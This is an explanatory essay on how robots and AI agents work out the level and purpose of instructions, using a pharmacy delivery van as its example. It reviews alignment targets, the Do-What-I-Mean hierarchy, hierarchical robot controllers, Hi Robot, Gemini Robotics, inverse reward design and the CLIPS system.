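A rule can forbid harmless conduct and permit dangerous conduct. The 30 km/h limit forbids driving at 31 km/h on an empty road at three in the morning, but permits 28 km/h on ice while children are crossing. A standard can give the right answer in both cases, but drivers have to predict what a court would consider reasonable. Rules take more effort to write, so they make most sense for situations that come up often. A pharmacy might want a rule for when nobody answers the door, which happens on its delivery rounds every day, and a standard for closed streets, where the best response varies.

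Legal standards also rely on courts, whose decisions make later cases easier to predict, but the van can't wait for a ruling. The legal distinction leaves open whose purposes the agent should serve when it applies a standard.

### From instructions to values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six candidates for what an AI system should match, each of which addresses some of the problems of the others.

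The simplest approach is for an agent to do exactly what a person asks. Gabriel illustrates the risk with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got just that. An agent could instead aim at what the person intends, but it might need a deep understanding of language and culture to work that out, and the person's intentions might be misinformed or harmful. The person may also have no intention that covers the case, just as a pharmacist who never imagined a closed street has no intention about what the van should do there.

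Revealed preferences are the ones that a person's behaviour shows. They are poor evidence about emergencies, because people rarely face them, and many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A pharmacist who always picks the cheapest courier for routine orders hasn't revealed much about late insulin. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that preferences may be adaptive, meaning that people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less.<br>

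*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also discusses whether an assistant should consider only its user or other people too. The question applies to the van, because the pharmacist gives the instructions but the patient needs the medicine.

Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They work better for the closed street, because the van can act on what the pharmacist would want if they knew about the barrier. But a rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone. An agent could serve the person's interests instead, but Gabriel points out that stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

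Gabriel's last target is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. An agent aligned to values can take account of rights and of other people, but someone has to choose the values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else.

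Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, for example by letting people direct an agent within limits that protect others. His list helps settle whose wishes or welfare should guide an interpretation. It doesn't sort instructions by detail or strictness, so "Turn left" and "Never endanger a pedestrian" both count as instructions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, on Arbital, sorts agents into six levels by how well they understand the people they work for. Its example is a hypothetical, very capable AI instructed to "cure cancer". At the lowest level, the AI might propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient. The table applies the same levels to the van.

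| Level | What the agent can do | The van at the closed street |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of human intentions | It plans for the stated task, and people must check every side effect. | It proposes driving through the road crew, and the pharmacist has to veto the plan. |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | It knows broadly what people care about, so it proposes fewer bad plans. | It rejects that plan before asking for approval. |
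| Do What You Know I Understood | It reports differences between what people expect to happen and what it expects. | It tells the pharmacist that the usual route will make the parcel late. |
| Do What I Know I Mean | It uses a detailed model of the user to infer what they want and why. | It infers that the dose matters more than the doorstep, and suggests meeting the patient at the barrier. |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | It notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. | It warns that a doctor has just changed the prescription. |
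| Extrapolated Volition | It does what it thinks the user, or everyone, would request with greater knowledge and better reasoning. | It decides for itself whether to deliver the medicine at all. |

A higher level is not always safer. Arbital says that an agent which thinks new information would change the user's mind should normally warn the user rather than act on its prediction. It also says that people may stop checking an agent that is nearly always right, and contrasts success rates of 99 per cent and 99.999999 per cent. A pharmacy that makes 1,000 deliveries a week would have about ten mistakes a week at the lower rate and about one every 1,900 years at the higher rate.

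The hierarchy does not cover how strictly an agent must follow its instructions. An agent's level also indicates little about how its instructions are worded, since a pharmacist could give the instruction "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street" to an agent at any of the six levels.

### Who bears the risk of error

With a movement instruction, most bad decisions would be the pharmacist's, because the van only has to turn the wheels correctly. Each higher level leaves more for the van to get wrong: the parking space with a subtask, the route with a goal, and the patient's privacy with a purpose. The pharmacist can also get a goal wrong, for example by naming the wrong house. A mistake in a standing policy, or in the van's interpretation of it, can affect every delivery until someone notices.

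The U.S. Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and Miller likewise leaves overall responsibility with the supervisor. A careless officer can be punished, but a van can't pay compensation or lose its job, so the patient and the companies involved bear the consequences of its mistakes, even when it made the decision.

Moving up a level therefore helps only if the agent knows what the instruction giver would accept. An experiment with four US Army battalions shows how hard that can be to judge, even for trained people. Sixteen company commanders each received their battalion commander's orders and then two reports of unexpected events. In one, something blocked their mission, but they could still achieve the wider objective. In the other, they finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders' intent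 statements contained enough information to decide how to respond in both cases.

The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent. The researcher counted only 11, excluding three that matched by luck and three that differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted. Company commanders who had served under the same superior for longer did no better. Those who failed generally hadn't referred to the intent statement, and some stuck to their assigned mission while events nearby put the larger operation at risk.

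Whether such a success rate would justify improvising depends on how much worse a bad improvisation is than leaving the van waiting at the barrier. Suppose that waiting causes a loss of *L*, an unacceptable improvisation causes a loss of *C*, and an acceptable one causes no loss. If the van has a probability *q* of choosing an acceptable response, improvising has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*C* and is better than waiting only if this is less than *L*. If the loss from a bad improvisation is four times the loss from waiting, the van must choose acceptably more than 75 per cent of the time for improvising to be better.

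With a success rate of 17 in 32, improvising would be worthwhile only if a bad choice did less than about 2.1 times as much harm as waiting. With a rate of 11 in 32, the limit would be about 1.5 times. These figures are only illustrative, because a response that differed from a battalion commander's intent was not necessarily harmful, and success rates for company commanders may not apply to delivery vans.

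The pharmacist can raise *q* by explaining what would be acceptable, such as spending up to £20 or meeting the patient at the barrier. Setting a few strict limits, such as never giving the medicine to a neighbour, reduces *C* by ruling out the most harmful guesses. An abstract instruction is therefore safer when it comes with some strict, concrete ones.

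## How does a robot work out which level an instruction is on?

A robot can act on an instruction only when it reaches software that can use it. "Turn left" is already close to a steering command, but the steering software can't use "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street" until something else has chosen a route. Some robots therefore estimate the level of each instruction and plan at that level. Many newer robots convert every instruction into short commands of roughly the same size.

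### A hierarchy of controllers

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes a simple way to build a robot: a perception system passes a description of the world to a reasoning program, which commands the motors. This works badly because reasoning about distant goals is slow and avoiding obstacles has to be fast. A robot can instead have a hierarchy of controllers, in which each layer sends commands to the layer below and receives a simplified account of what is happening. Lower layers run much faster, plan less far ahead and handle more detail.

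The textbook's example is a delivery robot with three layers. It moves at a constant speed and has one whisker, a sensor that detects contact with an obstacle.

- The top layer holds a list of named places to visit. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them down with a time limit.
- The middle layer steers towards those coordinates and turns left whenever the whisker touches something. It reports when it has arrived or run out of time.
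- The bottom layer turns the wheels and reports the robot's position, its direction and the state of the whisker.

The middle layer can get the robot round an obstacle without involving the top layer. This keeps each layer simple, but the top layer may lack information it needs. In the textbook's program, the top layer moves on to the next place on its list whether the robot has arrived or run out of time. A pharmacy van with this program would try to get past the barrier at Mill Street until time ran out, then skip number 12 and drive to the next patient. The top layer would have no record that a street was closed.

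This robot accepts only lists of places, so its programmers chose the level of its instructions in advance. By contrast, a pharmacist talking to a van might give it an address in one sentence and tell it to reverse a little in the next.

### Cleanup World

Arumugam and colleagues built their 2017 system to handle that kind of variation. They tested it in Cleanup World, a simulated building with coloured rooms, open doors and objects that a robot can push. The system's planner can represent the building at three levels.

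| Level | What the planner represents | Example of a command |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Single steps north, south, east or west | "Go three down, four over, two up." |
| Middle | Rooms and doors | "Go to the door then go into the red room." |
| Highest | Rooms only | "Bring the chair to the blue room." |

The system translates each command into a reward function, which copes better with surprises than a fixed sequence of movements and makes the language model less dependent on a particular robot. A reward function for moving a chair describes where the chair should end up, regardless of whether the robot has wheels or legs. When the researchers tried the system on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, they replaced the four compass steps with driving forwards, driving backwards and turning, but left the upper levels unchanged.

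A model that had learned to associate "blue room" with room 1 would fail at "Take the block to the blue room" if somebody swapped the colours of the rooms. The researchers therefore had their model produce a "lifted" reward function, which requires the block to be in whichever room is blue. A separate module then identifies that room. In Cleanup World this module is only a lookup table, which is enough because each room has its own colour. A building with two chairs would require a more complex method to identify "the chair".

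The model chooses the level and the task together. Given a command *c*, it looks for the level *l* and the lifted reward function *m* that are jointly most probable:

(*l̂*, *m̂*) = argmax over *l* and *m* of Pr(*l*, *m* | *c*)

Choosing the level and the task together can lead to a more probable task than choosing the level first. Suppose the model gives the highest level a probability of 55 per cent, split into 30 per cent for moving the robot and 25 per cent for moving the chair, and gives the other 45 per cent to a single task at the middle level. If it chose the most probable level first, it would then choose to move the robot, which has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, instead of the middle-level task, which has a 45 per cent chance.

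To train and test the system, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. These people watched videos of ten tasks and wrote the command they would have given the robot, keeping to one of the three levels. This produced 3,047 usable commands. The researchers compared four language models, repeatedly training each on nine-tenths of the commands and testing it on the rest.

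| Language model | Correct level | Correct task |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation model | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Neural network that ignores word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Network that reads words in order, with separate parts for each level | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Network that reads words in order, with all parts shared between levels | 95.9% | 80.5% |

The network that ignored word order identified the level almost as well as the best model, but it usually got the task wrong. This suggests that the words themselves carry most of the information about level, whatever their order. Someone who mentions doors is probably speaking at the middle level, but word order may determine which door the robot should go through first.

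In another experiment, the researchers trained the best type of model on commands from one level and tested it on each of the three levels. The table gives the percentage of tasks it identified correctly.

| Level of training commands | Tested on lowest | Tested on middle | Tested on highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 77.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| Middle | 32.8% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Highest | 14.2% | 58.6% | 87.9% |

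On the highest-level commands, the model trained on that level was 87.9 per cent accurate, and the model trained on the lowest level was 23.3 per cent accurate. But the model trained on the middle level was 74.7 per cent accurate, probably because people talk about rooms at both the middle and highest levels.

Some of the errors arose because several people's detailed commands for pushing the chair to the green room gave a series of directions and never mentioned the chair. These commands looked almost identical to commands for the robot to go there alone, and the model mistook 16.7 per cent of the trips to the green room for tasks that involved moving an object. The model also interpreted 31 per cent of commands to go north as commands to go south. The robot in the videos faced south, and some people had used "north" to mean the direction it was facing.

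Identifying the level also saves planning time, because a planner working with rooms can ignore individual steps until it needs them. The researchers compared their hierarchical planner with one that always worked at the lowest level. In an enlarged building with 2¹⁸ possible states, the hierarchical planner was ready to move in under a second on 90 per cent of tasks, while the other planner took more than 20 seconds on half of them. These times cover only the 2,634 commands that the language model had interpreted correctly. In the original building, which had a sixteenth as many states, the hierarchical planner was slower in 23 per cent of cases, though by less than two seconds. Part of the gain came from using distance as a rough guide to which steps were promising, which the hierarchy made possible. Without that guide, the hierarchical planner was much less efficient in the larger building.

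People designed the three levels in advance, and the system can't add another. It also assigns each command to a single level, although some participants mixed levels even when asked not to. Every video started from the same arrangement of the building, so the test mostly measured whether the model could recognise new wordings of familiar tasks. The 80.5 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the system can handle requests nobody has made before.

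The system also doesn't represent why someone wants a task done. Suppose a person asks the robot to move a chair to the blue room so that a guest can sit down, and the guest then moves to the green room. The robot could identify the level and the task correctly and still push the chair into the empty blue room.

### Passing sentences between layers

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a sentence into movements. Such a model doesn't need a list of possible reward functions, but it learns mainly from short recordings of robots at work, so it may manage "pick up the cup" but struggle to make a sandwich. Developers often add a layer above it with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The upper model breaks a request into a series of short written commands, and the lower model turns each one into movement. According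 to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the language that passes between the two layers determines how finely the upper one can control the robot.

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, describe a system of this kind from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco. In one test, the robot is clearing a table and has picked up a bowl when the user objects, "that's not trash". The correction reaches the motors as follows:

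1. Software transcribes the speech into text.
2. The upper model, which normally runs once a second, runs again immediately.
3. It combines the user's words with images from cameras on the robot's base and wrist. The images allow it to work out that "that" refers to the bowl.
4. It produces a new short command, such as one to put the bowl down. It can also produce a spoken reply, which the system plays aloud and removes from the command.
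5. The lower model receives the command, the camera images and the current positions of the joints and gripper. It outputs a chunk of movements, meaning the next several actions for the robot to perform.
6. The lower model keeps producing chunks until the upper model changes the command.

The robot puts the bowl back on the table. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the user can signal that the robot may resume what it was doing.

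To train the upper model, the researchers recorded people operating the robots by remote control and divided the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. They then gave another model the images and the name of each skill, and asked it to invent something a user might have said beforehand, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper model learned from these invented requests how to choose the robot's next skill based on what a user says.

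The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, running each system 20 times on each task. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each command from the upper model fitted both the user's request and the scene. On this measure, Hi Robot averaged over 40 per cent higher than a version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the upper model. GPT-4o often lost track of the situation once the robot started moving, and in one case its command was to pick up the "bermuda triangle".

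That comparison favours Hi Robot, because GPT-4o had no training on the robots' data. A better test of the hierarchy is the comparison with a single model trained on the same invented requests but without an upper layer. The single model often cleared everything off the table when the user had asked for only some of the items. When a human expert replaced the upper layer and typed the short commands, the lower model carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the system's remaining mistakes came from choosing the wrong command rather than from clumsy movement.

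A hierarchy like this also affects how well a robot keeps to strict instructions, because the lower model never receives the user's original request. If a user is allergic to pickles, the upper model must take that into account in every command it issues. A version of Hi Robot trained without the invented requests put forbidden ingredients such as pickles in sandwiches, and nothing in the lower layer stopped it. A pharmacist's rule that only the patient may receive a parcel could be broken in the same way. Engineers can protect some hard constraints separately, as Google DeepMind's robots do with low-level systems for avoiding collisions, but it is harder to build such a system for every rule a user might mention.

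Shi and colleagues also point out that neither model has information about what the other can do, beyond what the training examples happen to contain. The upper model may issue a command that the lower model can't carry out, and receive no signal that the attempt failed.

### Google DeepMind's robots

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the first report on Google DeepMind's models of the same name, defined "embodied reasoning" as a model's ability to relate objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use the results for robotics. Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes a robot with two models. The upper model, called the orchestrator, specialises in embodied reasoning, and the lower model controls movement.

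The report traces the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" through the system. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, and decides which clothes to take. It might then command the lower model to pack the rain jacket. The lower model divides this into steps lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may divide those into movements such as closing the gripper. The user didn't mention rain or a jacket, but the orchestrator could infer the need for one because the request gave its purpose, a trip to London, and a forecast was available.

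The lower model can also adapt. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. Shakey's plan supervisor could repeat or skip steps, but only based on conditions its programmers had described.

Google DeepMind tested the full system on eight long tasks, scoring how much of each task the robot completed. The full system often scored near 80 per cent, while the lower model alone scored at most 44 per cent. The researchers also tried a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the orchestrator and recorded why subtasks failed.

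| Cause of failure | General-purpose orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong command | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Failing to carry out the command | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans and commands. With the general-purpose orchestrator, the robot failed about twice as often from attempting the wrong thing as from moving badly. With the specialised one, the two causes were equally common.

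### What makes a hierarchy work

Adding an upper layer doesn't guarantee good results. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, compared three systems at Google DeepMind that used the same lower model. One had no upper layer, one had a simple upper layer, and one combined the best design choices from their earlier experiments. They ran 15 tasks in simulation, with 200 trials of each. They also asked a real two-armed robot to put fruit on plates of matching colours.

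| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions | Fruit placed correctly by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| No hierarchy | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

The simple hierarchy made no difference on short tasks, where the user's instruction was already at a level the lower model could handle. It helped when the task was long or the instruction needed interpretation. For example, one indirect instruction was to put "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate, which the upper model could translate into a command about a mug.

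Hu and colleagues found that the upper model's size mattered little, but letting it reason before answering helped. The lower model's ability to follow varied wording mattered a great deal. In separate tests, they trained one lower model further on a single instruction, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3 to 32.0 per cent. The extra training had made the lower model good at that instruction but less responsive to all the others the upper model might send.

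The researchers also compared ways of deciding when the upper model should take over again. Checking whether the robot had completed the last command worked consistently well, even when the check made a moderate number of mistakes. Having the upper model predict how long each command would take worked worst, because the lower model's speed varied too much. Returning control at a fixed interval of four to eight seconds was a reasonable compromise. The completion check improves on the textbook robot, whose top layer responds the same way to an arrival and a timeout.

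In simulation, the best hierarchy received data on which objects were touching, which a real robot wouldn't have. The real robot used only camera images, and its advantage over the simpler systems was measured in only five trials. All the tests took place in scenes that stayed still unless the robot moved something, and the researchers assumed that delays in the upper model didn't matter. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a hierarchy would handle a street that closes while a van is driving towards it.

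Google DeepMind tried to reduce delays, among other things, in its next generation of models, released in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a new upper model that is better at understanding video and coordinating tools and multiple robots. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. In Google's own tests, it was 91.3 per cent accurate at identifying when an action should stop, with an average error of just under a second, but only 57.4 per cent accurate at judging which fifth of a task the robot had reached. Recognising the end of an action is evidently easier than judging how a longer job is going, which an upper layer must do to decide whether to change the plan. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newest model in the series that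 November. It is another lower-level model, which Google DeepMind describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

### Noticing what an abstraction leaves out

A robot can identify the level of an instruction correctly and still fail, because every level of abstraction omits something that may turn out to be important. Cleanup World's highest level leaves out doors, which does no harm as long as all the doors are open. If somebody shut one, a planner working only with rooms could not represent the problem.

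Quartey's doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), suggests that a robot should wait until it has an instruction before deciding what to represent. The robot keeps its detailed observations and builds a simpler description for each task. One of Quartey's systems, LIMP, translates an instruction into a formal statement of what must happen and in what order. It then builds a map containing the objects and places the instruction refers to. The user can inspect this interpretation and correct it before the robot moves. In tests with 150 instructions in five real environments, LIMP did particularly well on instructions that involved complicated sequences or places to avoid, but less well when people left their preferences unstated.

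A second system, PACTS, monitors conditions while the robot works. Its controllers generate movements and predict whether certain conditions hold, such as whether a door is open. In one simulated run, the robot had to open a barrier and then push a block into position. The experimenters closed the barrier after it had opened. PACTS detected the change, made a new plan, reopened the barrier and went back to the block.

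A van that could do the same at Mill Street would be a clear improvement on one that waited with its indicator on. But in the simulation, people had told the system in advance that the state of the barrier mattered. They supplied the list of conditions and the description of what each skill does. If the block had jammed against something that wasn't on the list, PACTS might not have been able to describe what had gone wrong.

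Quartey treats this as an open problem and illustrates it with a robot that must move a book from a table to a sofa. A description containing the book, the table and the sofa is enough to understand the request, but not to carry it out if another object blocks the robot's grip or the book would slide off the cushion. The instruction gives no hint of either problem, and adding every object in the room to the description would make planning impractical.

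Quartey proposes starting with a small description and using failures to expand it. If the robot repeatedly fails to find a way to grasp the book, it could examine the objects nearby. If an action has an unexpected effect, the robot could look for a property that its description lacks. It could use a language model to guess what is missing, and would then test the guess against measurements and new observations. This is more manageable than McCarthy's qualification problem because the robot only has to explain a difficulty it has met.

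The robot would also have to distinguish between something it hasn't observed and something that isn't there. If a lorry blocks a van's view, the van has no record of a barrier in Mill Street, but it also has no evidence that the street is open. Agreement between parts of the system can be misleading too. If the robot identifies the wrong book at the start, its plan, movements and updated map may all be consistent with one another but wrong.

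Quartey recommends testing whether robots notice when experimenters deliberately leave something relevant out of a task. The dissertation doesn't report any results from such tests.

Learning from failures also can't correct omissions that never cause a failure the robot can detect. A van that leaves medicine at the house of a patient who has gone to hospital has still completed its delivery, so it has no reason to add the patient's location to its description. To recognize the failure, it would need to know that the delivery was meant to get the medicine to the patient.

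## How can an agent infer what an instruction was for?

A delivery van can treat an instruction as evidence of what the delivery is meant to achieve. A pharmacist who says "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street" assumes an ordinary morning, with the street open and the patient at home, and chooses words that would work well then. The van can consider which aims would have made those words a sensible choice, and then pursue the most likely ones in the situation it is actually in.

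An instruction can be strong evidence of what someone wants on one point and almost no evidence on another. The pharmacist's sentence makes it very likely that the parcel should go to number 12 rather than number 14, but it is little evidence of what to do if the patient is in hospital. A pharmacist who wants the parcel left on the doorstep regardless would give the same instruction on an ordinary morning as one who wants the patient to have the medicine wherever they are.

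### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a calculation for robots whose instructions are reward functions. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function includes no penalty for lava. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it maximises her reward function literally.

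The calculation uses four things:

- The stated reward, *s*, is the reward function that Alice wrote.
- The design environment, *D*, is the setting she had in mind when she wrote it, which contains no lava.
- The true reward, *w*, is what she actually wants. The robot doesn't know this, so it considers many candidates.
- The prior, Pr(*w*), is the probability the robot gives each candidate before it receives the stated reward.

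The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would like in the design environment. Let *V*(*w*, *s*) be the average value, according to *w*, of what the robot would do in *D* if it pursued *s*. The probability that Alice writes *s* is then:

Pr(*s* | *w*, *D*) = exp(*βV*(*w*, *s*)) / *Z*(*w*)

*β* represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If it is zero, she chooses at random, so her choice reveals nothing. If it is large, she nearly always chooses one of the best. The normalising term *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*βV*(*w*, *s′*)) over every reward function *s′* she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

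Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with evidence, then gives the posterior, which is each candidate's probability once the robot has the stated reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Pr(*w* | *s*, *D*) ∝ Pr(*w*) × exp(*βV*(*w*, *s*)) / *Z*(*w*)

The normalising term matters because some candidates give a high score to everything. Suppose that *β* is 1 and Alice could have written only two reward functions, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. She writes the first. The robot considers three candidates for her true reward and initially treats them as equally probable.

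| Candidate for the true reward | Value of dirt path | Value of crossing grass | Chance that Alice would choose the dirt path | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass, indifferent to lava | 2 | 1 | 73% | 37% |
| Dislikes grass, hates lava | 2 | 1 | 73% | 37% |
| Likes every route equally | 10 | 10 | 50% | 25% |

Without the normalising term, the candidate in which Alice likes every route would easily score highest, because exp(10) is about 3,000 times as large as exp(2). But if Alice liked every route equally, she would have had no reason to favour the dirt path. Dividing by *Z*(*w*) accounts for this.

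The two candidates that penalize grass end up equally probable in the robot's posterior, even though they value lava completely differently. No route in the design environment crosses lava, so both candidates give the same value to everything the robot could do in that environment. The robot has therefore learned something about grass but nothing about lava.

In realistic problems, the normalising term is very hard to calculate, because each part of the total requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they used a random sample of the reward functions that Alice could have written. In the second, they worked out how the robot would behave in the design environment under the stated reward, treated that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it *β* times, and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's aims from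 what they do.

A robot that is unsure of the true reward but maximises its average score across the candidates behaves as if it were certain of the average candidate, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it careful. The researchers had the robot draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across that sample. The robot still heads for the target because the likely candidates give dirt and grass similar scores, but it goes round the lava because their scores for lava differ.

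Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding 100 to every score under one candidate wouldn't change which route scores highest under it, but it could change which candidate counts as the worst. The researchers compared several ways of setting the reference point. The best used the robot's average behaviour in the design environment, which encourages the robot to keep doing roughly what Alice expected.

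### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with different types of terrain. The design environment was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test environment was 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured how often the robot drove onto lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but its stated reward gave lava an arbitrary weight because Alice had never considered it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in the design environment, but in the test environment one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might drive to the lava if it was closer than a real target. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in the design environment, so a robot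 using inverse reward design chose a target that both sensors recognised.

In the hardest versions, the robot could not identify lava directly. It received 50 measurements of each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers scored a target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and used 1,000 examples to fit a formula that predicted these scores from the measurements. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava about as well as it had in the simple versions. The task became much harder for every method when the robot first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then score the label, because it could easily label lava as a target and the later reasoning used only the label.

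The method beat literal interpretation, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the stated rewards themselves, so the experiment didn't test mistakes that real designers make. The researchers acknowledge that such mistakes may follow patterns their model leaves out.

The robot also needs to know the design environment. The researchers could supply it exactly, but a pharmacist doesn't describe the conditions they had in mind when they instructed a van. The van might reconstruct those conditions from what the pharmacist knew at the time, but a mistake could be serious. If the van wrongly assumed that the pharmacist knew about the roadworks on Mill Street, it would treat an instruction to use that street as evidence that the pharmacist wanted it to drive through them.

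### What caution costs

Suppose a robot can take a long route that scores 2 or a short route over terrain its designer never considered. Under three equally probable candidates for the true reward, the short route scores 6, 5 or −2. Its average score is (6 + 5 − 2) / 3 = 3, so a robot that maximises the average takes the short route. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route, because the short one could score −2.

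If the short route really scores −2, the cautious agent is 4 points better off. If it scores 6 or 5, the cautious agent is 4 or 3 points worse off. Over many choices like this, the cautious agent scores an average of 1 point less per choice. That loss may be worth accepting if −2 represents a van stuck in a flooded underpass, but not if it represents a ten-minute delay.

An agent that maximises the average can also be cautious. If the lowest of the three scores were below −5, the short route's average would fall below 2, and both agents would take the long route. Their choices differ when the possible harm is moderate, or severe but improbable. Worst-case planning ignores probability, so a candidate in the agent's sample can rule out the short route even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

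A less extreme method is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the average value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent that can either cut through a square with an unknown reward or go round it. Cutting through has an average value of 8.0, against 5.2 for going round. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the value of cutting through falls to 2.7, so the agent goes round. In the earlier two-route example, the standard deviation is about 3.6, and a penalty of just 0.3 standard deviations would be enough to make the agent take the long route. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much average performance to give up for safety.

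Caution also makes an agent miss good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Unfamiliar things are also common in real towns, so a van that avoided everything its designers hadn't considered, such as street markets or temporary traffic lights, might struggle to complete its route. The researchers expected robots to eventually use their uncertainty to choose what to ask the designer, as well as to avoid danger.

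### From reward functions to sentences

People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that the others are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe inverse reward design as the same kind of reasoning applied to reward functions.

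Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system that interprets requests in this way. The system, called CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal and a plan for how both they and the robot will achieve it. It also assumes that a request mentions only a few important steps of that plan. CLIPS works as follows:

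1. It lists the possible goals and works out how the person and the robot could achieve each one together.
2. It calculates how well the person's actions so far fit each plan.
3. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to say the actual sentence if they had that plan in mind.
4. It combines these results into a probability for each goal and plan.
5. It chooses the robot's action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over everything the person might want.

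Leaving out some details, the calculation in step 4 is:

Pr(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ Pr(goal, plan) × Pr(actions | plan) × Pr(words | plan)

The robot treats only the person's actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it also counted its own actions, it might stand still and then conclude from its inactivity that the goal required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems and each coloured key opens doors of the same colour. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS fetches both. In another, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS can't infer whether the person wants the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocks the door that leads to both.

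A hundred people also judged what the person in the puzzles wanted and how the robot should help. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen actions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct actions that it chose.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Human judges | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| CLIPS using words only | 55% | 90% | 83% |
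| CLIPS using actions only | 31% | 43% | 40% |
| Better of two literal methods | – | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 37% |

No method could reach 100 per cent on the true goal, because some puzzles didn't contain enough information to identify it. Completing the task took about 55 per cent more steps with the literal methods than with CLIPS. GPT-4V did poorly, but it is an old OpenAI model, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

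CLIPS also did well on 25 household problems. In one, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to infer that it should bring three of each. Literal interpretation led to plans 48 per cent longer.

These tests favoured CLIPS in some ways. The simulated person generally followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes people have. The tests also included only a few possible goals, and CLIPS checked every one, which would be impractical with a long list.

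CLIPS also assumes that the person plans with accurate information about the current situation. If a pharmacist sent a van down Mill Street without knowing that roadworks had closed it, CLIPS would search for a goal that explained choosing a closed street. Inverse reward design avoids this mistake by interpreting an instruction in the environment the person had in mind when giving it. A van would need to combine the two approaches, interpreting the instruction based on what the pharmacist believed and choosing its actions based on what its cameras detect.

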